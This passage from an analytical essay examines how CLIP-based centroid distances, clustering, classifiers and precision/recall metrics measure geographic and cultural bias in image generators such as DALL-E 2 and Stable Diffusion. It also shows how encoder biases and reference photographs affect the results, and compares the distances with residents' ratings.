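The earlier score of 0.892 between American and no-country images is this proximity averaged over the five models in *Exposing Blindspots* (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). The score is 0.888 for China and Korea (0.835 to 0.932) and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria (0.811 to 0.911). The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three pairs is uncertain. But the other pairs help interpret the first score, since the no-country images are about as close to the American ones as the Chinese images are to the Korean ones.

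A proximity of 0.89 also allows for real differences, since Country B has that score even though a quarter of its images would have to change cluster to match the default. The United States is the only Western country among the six, so a generally Western look would count as American. The paper shows sample images from two of the models for brides and grooms, chefs and farmers, and the American and default versions are almost identical.

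Part of the resemblance may be about period instead of place. The researchers also gave each image a score for how traditional or modern it looks,

s = cos(x, μ<sub>trad</sub>) − cos(x, μ<sub>mod</sub>),

where x is the image's CLIP vector and the two other vectors are reference points for traditional and modern images. The average score was between −0.05 and −0.10 for the United States and between −0.04 and −0.08 for the default, depending on the model. For the other five countries it was between −0.03 and 0.04. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals mostly came out as traditional, but often as modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. A default that looks modern will therefore be near the United States in these models, even if a modern house in Seoul would match it just as well.

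### What the clusters may hide

Reducing 512 or more numbers to two loses any difference that lies in other directions. The loss could be serious because the method pools all 36 subjects before reducing them. The directions of greatest variation probably separate food from people and people from landscapes. The difference between a Korean and a Chinese wedding is much smaller and might hardly affect the first two components. The paper doesn't report how much of the variation these two components keep.

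The score depends on the number of clusters, which the paper also leaves out. Every pair of countries has a proximity of 1 if there is only one cluster, and 0 if each image has its own cluster. In the example above, merging the first and third clusters would leave country C and the default each with 70 images in one cluster and 30 in the other, raising their proximity from 0.56 to 1.

Cluster shares also don't measure how far images move. If every image in a set shifts slightly across a cluster boundary, the shares change completely, while a larger shift within a cluster doesn't change them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also treats all clusters as equally different, although a garden wedding may be much closer to a beach wedding than to a plate of food. The distance between centroids, by contrast, depends on the size of the shift, regardless of cluster boundaries. Reporting both measures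 for each subject, with several numbers of clusters, would show which findings depend on these choices.

### Sorting default images by country

K-means clusters aren't labeled by country. To get the share of default images assigned to each country, a researcher can train a classifier on the location images to predict which country's prompt produced each one, then run it on the default images and count the predictions.

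A study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2024 examined DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 across 30 countries, three from each of ten cultural groups, and nine subjects, including food, architecture and festivals. For each subject, the researchers trained two types of image network on 50 images per country from each model. They then used the networks to sort 1,500 images per model, generated from prompts that named no country.

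On average, the group of India, Indonesia and Pakistan received only 16.5% of the share its population would suggest, and the African group received 47%. Population is one of several possible standards, but a shortfall of this size would remain under many others. More surprisingly, the English-speaking group of the United States, Canada and Britain received about 24% of DALL-E 2's images but only about 3% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's. The Latin European and Eastern European groups together received about 45% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images.

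The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. The researchers asked for "a special" food or building "from a country" because they wanted distinctive cultural content. A model is less likely to produce an ordinary American kitchen from such a prompt. The shares therefore measure what the models draw when a user asks for something special from an unnamed country, which could differ a lot from what they draw for "a kitchen".

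The two classifiers also disagreed about some groups. One assigned 14% of DALL-E 2's images to the Nordic group, and the other assigned 25%. They assigned 23% and 8.5% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, respectively, to the East Asian group. With 1,500 images, a share of 10% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the choice of classifier affects the results far more than sampling error does.

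Classification errors can produce a large share out of almost nothing. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of Nigerian-looking weddings and wrongly labels 10% of all other weddings as Nigerian. If 2% of the default images really look Nigerian, it will report 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%. A researcher who knows both rates can correct for this. If q is the reported share, s the rate of correct recognition and f the rate of false labels, the true share is

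p = (q − f) / (s − f),

which gives (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02. Location images that the classifier didn't see in training can supply the two rates, although its error rate on default images may be different.

### Why a centroid cannot give shares

In the earlier example with two types of wedding, two different default sets were both 0.272 from the second type. One was a mixture with 20% of its images from the second type, and in the other every image had shifted by about 10 degrees. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearer type would distinguish these sets because it labels each image before anything is averaged. It would assign 20% of the mixture to the second type and none of the shifted set.

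A more elaborate calculation with centroids does not solve the problem. A researcher could write the default centroid as a weighted sum of the country centroids and read the weights as shares. This works if the default images are a mixture of the location images. But it would also give weights of 80 to 20 for the shifted set, where no image belongs to the second type.

Sorting has the reverse weakness, because it ignores differences of degree. If every image moved from just below the midpoint between the two types to just above it, the reported share would jump from 0% to 100%. A classifier that has to choose one of 30 countries will also assign a country to a plain bowl of rice on a white table. Publishing its confidence for each image, or adding an option for images that show no particular country, would make the shares easier to trust.

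Like centroid distance, sorting depends on how the model draws each country. If the model sets all its Nigerian weddings in villages, the classifier learns that pattern and will assign a default image that would suit Lagos to some other country. But sorting does show when a model ignores the place name, because the classifier then can't tell new Nigerian images from those of other countries. Centroid distance would be close to zero in that case, which looks like good representation.

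Training the classifier on real photographs would remove the dependence on the model's own images, but photographs often contain few clues to the country. *Where Do Images Come From?* tested GeoCLIP, a network that predicts where a photograph was taken, on web images whose captions mention a place. GeoCLIP named the right country for 55% of roads and 40% of houses, but only 30% of wedding dresses and 20% of kitchens. It named the right continent for only 43% of wedding dresses.

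### Precision, recall and coverage

Another approach drops the country labels and measures where generated images fall relative to real ones. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) draws a sphere around each real image, extending to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, the spheres mark the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region, and is used to measure realism.

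Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn around the generated images. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) argues for coverage instead, which is the number of spheres around real images that contain at least one generated image. Both are meant to measure how much of the variety in the real images a model reproduces.

The three measures can differ greatly. For example, suppose four real images lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, and each sphere reaches to the nearest neighbour (k = 1). The spheres then have radii of 1, 1, 2 and 4.

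| Positions of the generated images | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 20 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5, 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the generated images are so close together that their spheres have a radius of only 0.1 and contain no real images, so recall is zero even though the generated images lie between two real ones. In the second row, a single failed image at 20 has a sphere with a radius of 19.4, which contains three of the four real images and raises recall to 75%. Coverage stays the same, and this resistance to outliers is the main argument for using it.

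Coverage also has a limitation, because one generated image is enough to fill a sphere. In the third row, two images fill all four spheres. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) tested this by gradually making generated samples more varied. Coverage stayed at 1 as the parameter controlling their variety rose from 0.2 to 1, then fell to 0 once the parameter exceeded 1.

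Coverage therefore can't replace sorting when measuring cultural representation. If 249 of 250 default wedding images were at position 0.5 and one was at 4, coverage would still be 100%, but a user who asked for one image would almost never see the kind at 4.

### Realistic images with little variety

*Where Do Images Come From?* used precision and recall to compare its 250 Stable Diffusion 1.3 images per object and country with real images from the web collection the model was trained on. Across countries and continents, precision was moderate to high, meaning that the generated houses and cars mostly resembled some real ones. Recall was near zero, so the generated images reproduced very little of the real variety.

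Tightly packed images have tiny spheres, which can produce such a result, as the first row of the table shows. Near-zero recall is therefore good evidence of repetition, but the generated images may still be close to some of the real ones. Coverage would probably have been higher.

A separate measure also found repetition. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. It starts from the table of cosine similarities between all N images, divides it by N, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, which add up to 1. The score is

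exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>).

The Vendi score of a set of N images is 1 if all the images are identical and N if every pair has a cosine similarity of zero. For a set split equally between two types with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 1.65. On average, the real images' score was 2.7 times the generated images' score.

Some of this gap may come from the prompts. The generated images all came from bare prompts such as "photo of a car in India", whereas web captions often contain more detail. A short prompt tends to produce a close-up of the object, while web photographs show it in many settings. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used only real images with captions of at most ten tokens, or word pieces, but they acknowledge that the difference in detail may still contribute to the gap.

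More variety can also come from errors. The generated American kitchens had a Vendi score of 1.67 and the Moroccan ones 2.52, although the training data contained 30,818 images of American kitchens and only 144 of Moroccan ones. Some of the extra variety in the Moroccan images came from outdoor scenes and images with no kitchen. Researchers need to measure precision or check the images by eye to separate such errors from real variety.

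### Comparing regions with real photographs

The most detailed test of regional differences against photographs is *DIG In*, in which Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) evaluated five image generators of the time, including versions 1.5 and 2.1 of an open latent diffusion model. Their main reference was GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by residents of six world regions. They used 27 objects, with 180 photographs of each object per region, and generated equally many images from each type of prompt. They calculated precision and coverage with vectors from Inception instead of CLIP.

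For prompts that named only the object, such as "car" or "stove", precision and coverage were similar for all six regions, so these default images were not especially close to photographs from Europe or the Americas. In Naik and Nushi's tables, by contrast, the default images were much closer to the models' own images of Germany than to their images of Nigeria.

Both results can be right. In GeoDE, the object must fill at least a quarter of the picture, which leaves less room for streets, rooms and people. A bag or a toothbrush may also look similar in many places. Equal precision also doesn't guarantee equal resemblance. Hall and colleagues point out that a region with more varied objects has larger spheres, so generated images can fall inside them more easily.

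But the contrast also suggests that some of the distance in studies without photographs comes from the location images. When Hall and colleagues added the region to the prompt, precision and coverage fell for four of the five models. Scores tended to be lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. The images generated for "car in Africa" almost all showed boxy off-road vehicles in deserts or countryside, which are rare in the real photographs from Africa. The stoves generated for West Asia were often basins of burning coal or stood outdoors.

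In such a case, images generated from the plain prompt "car" match African cars better than those from "car in Africa", so a large centroid distance between the two generated sets would partly reflect the exaggerated African images. Naming a country instead of a region generally increased coverage, which suggests that vague place names lead to more stereotyped images than specific ones.

Some models left the requested object out of images. Hall and colleagues used CLIPScore to compare each image with the object's name and examined the 10th percentile of the scores. Adding a region to the prompt lowered it for every model. Some images generated from bag prompts contained scenery from the region but no bag, and when the prompt named a country, the lowest-scoring bag images often showed the national flag. A missing bag also moves the centroid, but that shift isn't evidence of whose bags the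 default images show.

### How the choice of photographs changes the result

Hall and colleagues repeated their test with Dollar Street, a photo collection that focuses on poor and remote households and does not require the object to fill much of the picture. Most patterns stayed the same, but for Africa, adding the region to the prompt now improved the scores instead of lowering them, probably because the stereotyped images resembled the low-income settings in the photographs. The same generated images can therefore seem to misrepresent Africa or to represent it fairly well, depending on which African homes are in the reference photographs.

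Smaller choices by photographers also affect coverage. The default dog images had lower coverage for West Asia than for other regions. More of the West Asian dogs in GeoDE lie by grass and were photographed from above, which has little to do with how dogs differ between regions. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) uses the same 27 objects from GeoDE, so agreement between the two studies would not show that the result holds for other photographs.

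Web photographs are easier to collect in large numbers, but their selection is even less controlled. *Where Do Images Come From?* used a language model to find place names in English captions for 20 subjects. In the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, about 55% of the captions had no location, rising to 83% for kitchens. Of the captions with a location, 77% referred to 15 countries. Photographs with a named place are also unlikely to be typical, since people tend to mention the place when they are selling a house, describing a holiday or reporting news.

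For example, the collection has 715 images of Norwegian roads, with a Vendi score of 8.8, and 274 of Mexican roads, with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian captions are mostly about mountains, views and bridges, while the Mexican ones also mention police and migrants. Mexico's higher score therefore reflects what people photographed on the roads as well as the roads themselves. A model that reproduced both sets perfectly would score well on recall and still give a distorted picture of Mexico.

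Reference photographs are most useful when they are chosen to fit the question. To find out whether default wedding images resemble Nigerian weddings, a researcher would need photographs of many kinds of Nigerian wedding, with known proportions of city and village, rich and poor, and different religions. Comparing both the default images and the "in Nigeria" images with these photographs would then show which set is further from real Nigerian weddings.

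## How CLIP itself affects the distances

Real photographs can reveal a generator's mistakes about Nigeria, but the comparison still depends on an image encoder. If CLIP gives two different ceremonies nearly the same vector, adding more images will not separate their centroids. CLIP may also give the same ceremony very different vectors in a hall and in a field, in which case the centroids will separate because of the setting rather than the ceremony.

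### Two kinds of error

Suppose each image vector consists of separate blocks of numbers, one for the ceremony, one for the setting, one for the photographic style and so on. Real CLIP vectors mix these together, but the simple version shows what can go wrong. Write w<sub>k</sub> for block k's share of the squared length, which is the same for every image, and c<sub>k</sub> for the cosine between two images within that block. The cosine distance between the images is then

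Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> (1 − c<sub>k</sub>).

If each c<sub>k</sub> is an average over all pairs, the same formula gives one minus the mean pairwise similarity between two sets. The table compares two hypothetical encoders. "Unrelated" means a cosine of zero within the block.

| Difference between the images | Encoder with 10% ceremony, 30% setting | Encoder with 30% ceremony, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|
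| Unrelated ceremonies, same setting | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Same ceremony, unrelated settings | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Suppose one country has a completely different ceremony in the usual kind of hall, and another has the default ceremony in a field. The first encoder puts the country with the different ceremony much closer to the default, and the second encoder reverses the order. CLIP's vectors have no labelled blocks that would reveal its own shares, but its training captions probably mention beaches, crowds and black-and-white photographs more often than the names of particular rites. CLIP may therefore make both errors, placing different ceremonies too close together and exaggerating differences in setting.

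People and places are hard to separate in generated images because they tend to change together. In Ghosh's caste study, the portraits of low-caste and Shudra people showed them shirtless in farmland or in front of mud houses. The low similarity of these portraits to the "Indian person" images reflects differences in both the people and the places.

### Faces and the word "person"

Linguists call a form "unmarked" if it serves as the default, as "lion" does for the species, and "marked" if it needs something extra, as "lioness" does. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tests whether CLIP treats some groups of people as the unmarked case. It uses 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection in which crowd workers sorted faces into seven racial or ethnic groups. Wolfe and Caliskan calculated the cosine similarity between each photograph's embedding and the embeddings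 of "a photo of a person" and seven labels that name a group, such as "a photo of a Black person".

The plain label scored highest for 47.9% of the White faces, about 17% of the Middle Eastern faces, and roughly 5% or fewer of the faces in each of the other five groups. In a similar test with gender labels, it scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared only the plain label and the "white person" label. The plain label scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three datasets, so the size of the effect depends on the photographs.

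These percentages depend on CLIP's text encoder, which centroid distance doesn't use. They are more relevant to generators that encode prompts with it, since a "person" vector that already lies near those of White faces may lead to images of White people. Urman and colleagues apply the idea of markedness to rewritten prompts by measuring how much more detail the rewriter adds about a named culture than about the default.

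Wolfe and Caliskan also measured the similarity between images within each group, which is relevant to averaged image embeddings. Excluding each image's similarity to itself, the average was 0.573 for White faces, 0.604 for Black faces and 0.626 for Indian faces. Differences in age don't explain the pattern, because among people aged 40 to 49 the similarity was still 0.598 for White faces and 0.644 for Southeast Asian faces. Wolfe and Caliskan attribute the higher values to CLIP giving race more weight when a person isn't White. Another possibility is that the photographs of White people vary more in clothing, setting or quality.

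On either explanation, CLIP can make a group look uniform even if the generator doesn't. As in the earlier example of repetitive and varied weddings, the more uniform group gets a higher mean pairwise similarity to the default, but the effect is small here. With a centroid cosine of 0.95 and a default set as varied as the White faces, the score would be 0.544 for a group as varied as the White faces and 0.569 for one as uniform as the Indian faces. Ghosh and Caliskan's scores of 0.74 for Australia and 0.43 for India differ in the opposite direction and by far more, so this distortion can't have produced that difference.

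### American identity and skin tone

*American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) uses more tightly controlled photographs, the neutral-expression pictures from the Chicago Face Database. The 597 people in the database were all recruited in the United States. They wear the same grey T-shirt and face the camera against a white background, so differences in clothes and scenery can't explain the results.

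One test compares the photographs with eight words for an in-group, such as "we", "our" and "familiar", and eight for an out-group, such as "they" and "other". For each image x, let s(x) be its average cosine with the first group of words minus its average cosine with the second. The effect size for White and Asian faces is

d = (mean of s for White faces − mean of s for Asian faces) / standard deviation of s.

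A positive value means the White faces lie closer to the "we" words. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Wolfe and Caliskan ran the test on CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, which have different training methods and data.

| Groups compared | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Asian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| White and Black | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
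| White and Latino | 0.45 | −0.49 | 0.65 |

The models' results agree only for the first pair. For White and Latino faces, SLIP gives an effect about as large as CLIP's but with the opposite sign. A researcher who tested only one of the models would have had no evidence that the result depended on the model.

CLIP's associations include both accurate demographic patterns and stereotypes. When Wolfe and Caliskan ranked photographs by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each American state, the racial mix of the top results followed the census fairly well (R² = 0.74). But the phrase "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian faces than to White ones (effect size 1.19), although everyone photographed had volunteered in the same country. In the same study, another model, BLIP, answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 97%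 of White people and 3% of Asian people.

The last experiment used CLIP to steer an image generator, VQGAN, which changed each photograph step by step to increase its CLIP similarity to "an American person". Over the first 80 steps, the average brightness of Black people's foreheads rose by 35%. The increase was about 20% for Latino people, 16% for White people and 13% for Asian people at their brightest. Later steps added flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair.

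This shows that skin tone can strongly affect CLIP's image vectors, at least in the direction of the word "American". The exact percentages are less informative because White people's foreheads also became brighter, so the generator may brighten most portraits. A comparison with "a person" or "a Nigerian person" would show how much of the brightening depends on the nationality. Still, if skin tone accounts for much of the vector, a default set of White guests and a Nigerian set of Black guests will be far apart even when the ceremony, food and hall are the same. That distance would correctly indicate a difference in who appears, but a reader might mistake it for a difference in wedding customs.

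### Poorer homes and non-Western places

*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) compared each photograph in Dollar Street, which records each household's income, with a description of its topic, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.233 for the poorest quarter of the images and 0.256 for the richest. Two larger encoders also gave the poorest quarter the lowest score, with wider gaps of 0.036 and 0.042, although the encoders' scores may not be on comparable scales.

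Nwatu and colleagues then used CLIP to search the collection by topic. If the collection had 100 photographs of a topic, they took the 100 images that best matched the topic's name and counted how many showed that topic. This search missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter. For toilet paper, it found 86.5% of the photographs from the richest homes and 7.3% of those from the poorest.

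Part of this gap comes from the topic names. The "toilet paper" in some poor homes was grass, a leaf or a newspaper, so it is hardly an error for an encoder to place a photo of a leaf far from the words "toilet paper". A centroid distance avoids that problem because it compares only images, but it doesn't account for a leaf and a paper roll serving the same purpose.

The study also calculated centroids for real photographs by averaging their CLIP image vectors by topic, country and income. By this measure, toilets in poor Nigerian homes resembled backyards in rich Chinese homes, and beds in poor Malawian homes resembled walls in rich French homes. Across toilets, backyards, beds and floors in Nigeria, Colombia and India, poor homes tended to resemble each other rather than rich homes, even when the country and topic differed.

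CLIP centroids can vary with income as well as country. The three countries furthest from the default in Naik and Nushi's tables all have low average incomes, so some of the distance attributed to Ethiopian culture may come from the difference between rich and poor rooms. A researcher could check this by adding prompts such as "a kitchen in a wealthy home in Ethiopia" and "a kitchen in a poor home in Germany".

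Dollar Street is poorly suited to separating the effects of income and geography. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists 2,141 low-income images from Africa and none from Europe. Only 280 of the 3,864 African images are from high-income homes, compared with 1,455 of the 2,898 European ones. Comparing simple averages for the two continents would therefore mostly mean comparing African homes with richer European ones.

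*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the language of the training captions is one cause of CLIP-type models' geographic weaknesses. It compares versions of SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP, each trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs. One version was trained only on pairs with English captions, as is common. Another was trained on images from the whole web, with non-English captions translated into English. Each result is an average over three training runs.

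| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects, Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard and mostly Western test | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| World region of a GeoDE photograph | 38.9% | 50.4% |

The English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. Its accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on worldwide data narrowed the gap only to 27.4 points. Developers who choose models by their ImageNet scores would pick the English-only version and might never notice these weaknesses.

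The last two rows are the most relevant to centroid distance because they don't involve the text encoder. Pouget and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors, with at most 25 examples per place, to predict where a photograph came from. The classifier was much less accurate with the English-only vectors. An image encoder trained mainly on English captions may therefore place two countries closer together than an encoder trained on more global data would.

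How easily a classifier can tell two countries' images apart doesn't correspond exactly to the cosine distance between their centroids, because a classifier can give extra weight to a small but useful difference and cosine distance can't. Two countries might be easy to tell apart and still have centroids only 0.01 from each other. The classifier may also have learned to recognise plug sockets, plants or daylight, which help identify a place but have little to do with its culture.

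### Newer encoders

*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor to SigLIP trained on more varied languages and on data adjusted to reduce bias. In one large version, a measure of how strongly the model associates objects with one gender fell from 34.8 to 6.6, but the gap in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups fell only from 32.0 to 30.4 percentage points. Correcting one bias evidently doesn't correct the others, so an encoder known as "debiased" may still be unsuitable for comparing countries.

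The DINO models, which learn without captions, also do worse on poorer homes. *DINOv2* (2023) reports Dollar Street accuracy of 67.4% for low-income homes and 90.5% for high-income ones, and 74.0% for Africa and 89.7% for Europe. The regional gap is about 17% of the European figure. The paper's text gives a larger regional gap than its table, but *DINOv3* (2025) agrees with the table. It reports a regional gap of just over 14% for the newer model, which still scores 23% lower on low-income homes than on high-income ones.

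English captions therefore can't be the only cause. But accuracy also depends on more than the encoder's vectors, because a DINO model can't name objects until researchers train it further with labelled images. The DINO studies follow the procedure in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which maps Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet labels. If the labelled stoves in that training are mostly Western, the model may mislabel a cooking fire even when the encoder's vector represents it well.

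The same procedure averages the results within each household before comparing regions, because photographs from one home look alike. Centroids calculated from real photographs need the same household averaging. Otherwise, a family that sent in 50 pictures would count 50 times as much as a family that sent in one.

The choice of training images seems to matter for these models too. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), an encoder trained on unselected images without labels improved on conventional encoders by 23% for low-income homes and 21% for Africa, with the smallest gains for rich homes, Europe and the Americas. The income gap has narrowed in some newer encoders, but none of these results justifies treating equal distances in two regions as equal real-world differences.

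### The circularity dispute

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP's embeddings are biased but defend using them on the grounds that Stable Diffusion 2.1 works with "the same embeddings" and that earlier research compared Stable Diffusion's images this way. They conclude that their results show biases of Stable Diffusion, some of which may originate in CLIP.

The first argument has a factual problem. They explain that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt, but their similarity scores come from an image encoder. They also name the ViT-L/14 text encoder, which belongs to the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Version 2.1 has a larger text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP trained on different data.

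Even if the encoders were identical, that would not make the measurement accurate, because they would share any errors. If a thermostat and a wall thermometer both read two degrees too low, setting the thermostat to 20 degrees will heat the room to 22, but the thermometer will show 20. Only a thermometer without the same fault would reveal the error.

Wolfe and Caliskan's experiment with VQGAN is a real example of this. The generator lightened faces as it increased their CLIP similarity to "an American person". A researcher who then scored the results with CLIPScore would rate the lighter faces as better pictures of Americans.

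DALL-E 2 comes closer to this situation than Stable Diffusion does, because it turns the prompt into a CLIP image vector and then generates an image from that vector. If the vector contains nothing about embroidery, DALL-E 2 has to fill it in based on its training, and could put German patterns on every Nigerian dress. A centroid distance based on a similar CLIP encoder would not detect the mistake.

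For Stable Diffusion, a shared bias is less of a threat to the main finding. If CLIP's text encoder leads the model to draw light-skinned people for "a person", the images do show light-skinned people, which anyone can see without CLIP. Ghosh and Caliskan confirmed this by looking at the images. Their inspection is a better defence than the shared encoder, but it supports only the broad pattern, not the precise scores. An image encoder that overweights skin tone would still exaggerate the gap between Britain and Ghana.

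The dispute matters less for newer generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 still use CLIP text encoders, but combine them with T5, a language model trained only on text. Qwen-Image instead encodes prompts with a model from the Qwen family. Outsiders generally can't check what closed commercial systems use. If a generator contains no part of CLIP, Ghosh and Caliskan's first argument doesn't apply, but the ordinary measurement errors remain.

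### Separating the encoder from the generator

The easiest check is to recalculate the distances with other encoders, since the images already exist. Comparing the order of the countries works best because each encoder has its own scale. Agreement between two versions of CLIP is weak evidence that the order doesn't depend on the encoder, as they probably share much of their training data and its gaps. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) supports this reasoning, as its title indicates. A more demanding test would compare CLIP, a model trained on worldwide captions and one of the DINO models.

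Research on faces has gone furthest in comparing encoders. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models for the first impressions people form from faces. A country ranking that held across a similar range of encoders would be much more convincing than one from ViT-B/32 alone. It could still be wrong if all the encoders overweight the same thing, such as skin tone or the difference between indoors and outdoors.

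Real photographs of known origin provide a check on that. Every real wedding takes place somewhere, so photographs have no default set, and the comparison has to be between named countries. Suppose the centroid distance is 0.10 between photographs of German and Nigerian weddings, and 0.30 between a model's images of them. Both distances use the same encoder, so its general sensitivity to skin tone or scenery doesn't explain the difference. The model has probably exaggerated the contrast, unless the photographs cover a different mix of weddings or the encoder reacts to something artificial in the generated images.

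The test also shows when an encoder is too coarse to distinguish two countries. If the distance between photographs of real Nigerian and Ghanaian weddings is no larger than the distance between two random halves of the Nigerian photographs, the embeddings provide no evidence of a difference between the countries. A small distance between generated images of Nigerian and Ghanaian weddings would then be little evidence about the generator. Nwatu and colleagues come close to this test with their averages, but they compare household topics across incomes and countries and include no generated images.

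Photographs still differ in many ways at once, so a researcher needs pairs of images that differ in only one respect to find out what changes an embedding. One set of pairs might keep the wedding but change the style, by removing the colour, cropping the picture or altering the light. Another might keep the room, guests and lighting but replace a white gown with Nigerian dress. In the simple model with blocks, each kind of pair isolates one term of the sum.

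For example, suppose removing the colour from one set of images moves its centroid by 0.08, and changing the clothes moves it by 0.03. If either the default or the Nigerian wedding set contained only black-and-white images, a distance of 0.08 between them could come entirely from colour.

The Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs made by psychologists, already offers this sort of control because it keeps clothing and background constant while the person changes. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) blended pairs of faces in gradual steps and found that CLIP tends to match faces of mixed ancestry with the label of the minority group, a pattern that follows the old American "one-drop rule". That test uses text labels, but the same blended faces could be used to measure how far each step moves the image vector. Wedding images are harder to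 blend. An editing model asked to change only the clothes may also change the faces or the room, so someone has to inspect the pairs before using them.

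## Do the distances agree with human judgement?

Controlled pairs of images can show what changes a CLIP vector, but only someone who knows a place can judge whether an image looks like it. Basu and colleagues collected such judgements from 540 people in 27 countries. Naik and Nushi tested the same models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, so residents' ratings can be compared with centroid distances for six countries. The two measures hardly agree for Stable Diffusion, and they tend to rank the countries in opposite orders for DALL-E 2.

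### Ratings from 27 countries

Each participant rated 80 images of ten common things: cities, beaches, houses, festivals, roads, dresses, flags, parks, weddings and kitchens. For an image of a house, participants rated how well it reflected the houses in their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Half the images came from prompts that named the participant's country and half from default prompts. The researchers mixed in trick questions, such as one about apples with a picture of mangoes, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed them.

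Default images scored 2.39 on average, and images from prompts that named the country scored 3.49. Only participants in the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) gave the default images more than 3. Participants in Greece (1.94), Japan (1.95) and Finland (2.03) rated them lowest. DALL-E 2's default houses scored 3.95 in the United States and Canada but 2.09 elsewhere.

The ratings correlated with population (0.64) but not with income per person (−0.03). Basu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more pictures from populous countries. The United States and India have by far the largest populations of the 27 countries and the two highest scores, so much of the correlation probably comes from them. Japan, with more than 120 million people, has the second-lowest score.

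The human ratings don't cover Nigeria, Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea, the three countries furthest from the default in Naik and Nushi's tables. Basu and colleagues tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but only two Nigerians and no Ethiopians responded. The clearest result from the embeddings therefore can't be checked against human ratings.

### Ratings beside distances

The table covers the six countries that appear in both studies. The distances are Naik and Nushi's averages over 64 situations, and the ratings are for default images only.

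| Country | DALL-E 2, distance | DALL-E 2, rating | Stable Diffusion, distance | Stable Diffusion, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.095 | 3.24 | 0.060 | 3.46 |
| Germany | 0.075 | 2.04 | 0.084 | 2.49 |
| Australia | 0.089 | 2.10 | 0.089 | 2.41 |
| Brazil | 0.081 | 2.65 | 0.109 | 2.72 |
| Mexico | 0.105 | 2.74 | 0.117 | 2.45 |
| India | 0.134 | 3.44 | 0.178 | 3.03 |

For DALL-E 2, countries with shorter distances generally have lower ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if short distances meant familiar-looking default images. Germany has the shortest distance and the lowest rating, and India has the longest distance and the highest rating. The rank correlation between closeness and rating is −0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six countries would give a correlation this negative, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although six countries is a very small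 sample.

The correlation between the distances and the human ratings is 0.14 for Stable Diffusion. The United States comes first on both measures, but India is last by distance and second by rating. Indian participants rated the default images 3.24 on average across both models, while Germans and Australians rated them 2.26.

### Why Germany and India come out differently

People in some countries may give higher ratings whatever they see. The ratings of images whose prompts named the country are a check on this. Indian participants gave DALL-E 2's images of India 4.00 and German participants gave its images of Germany 4.03, so neither group seems much more generous than the other. But they gave its default images 3.44 and 2.04 respectively, and rating habits can't easily account for a gap that large.

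They may account for the smaller gap in Stable Diffusion, where Indians gave the default images 3.03 and Germans 2.49. When asked separately how realistic the same images looked, Indians gave them 3.85 and Germans 3.33, a gap of 0.52 that almost equals the first gap of 0.54. For DALL-E 2 the gap in realism was only 0.09. Realism isn't an independent check, because a familiar scene may also look more real. Still, the evidence that the ratings conflict with the distances is much stronger for DALL-E 2 than for Stable Diffusion.

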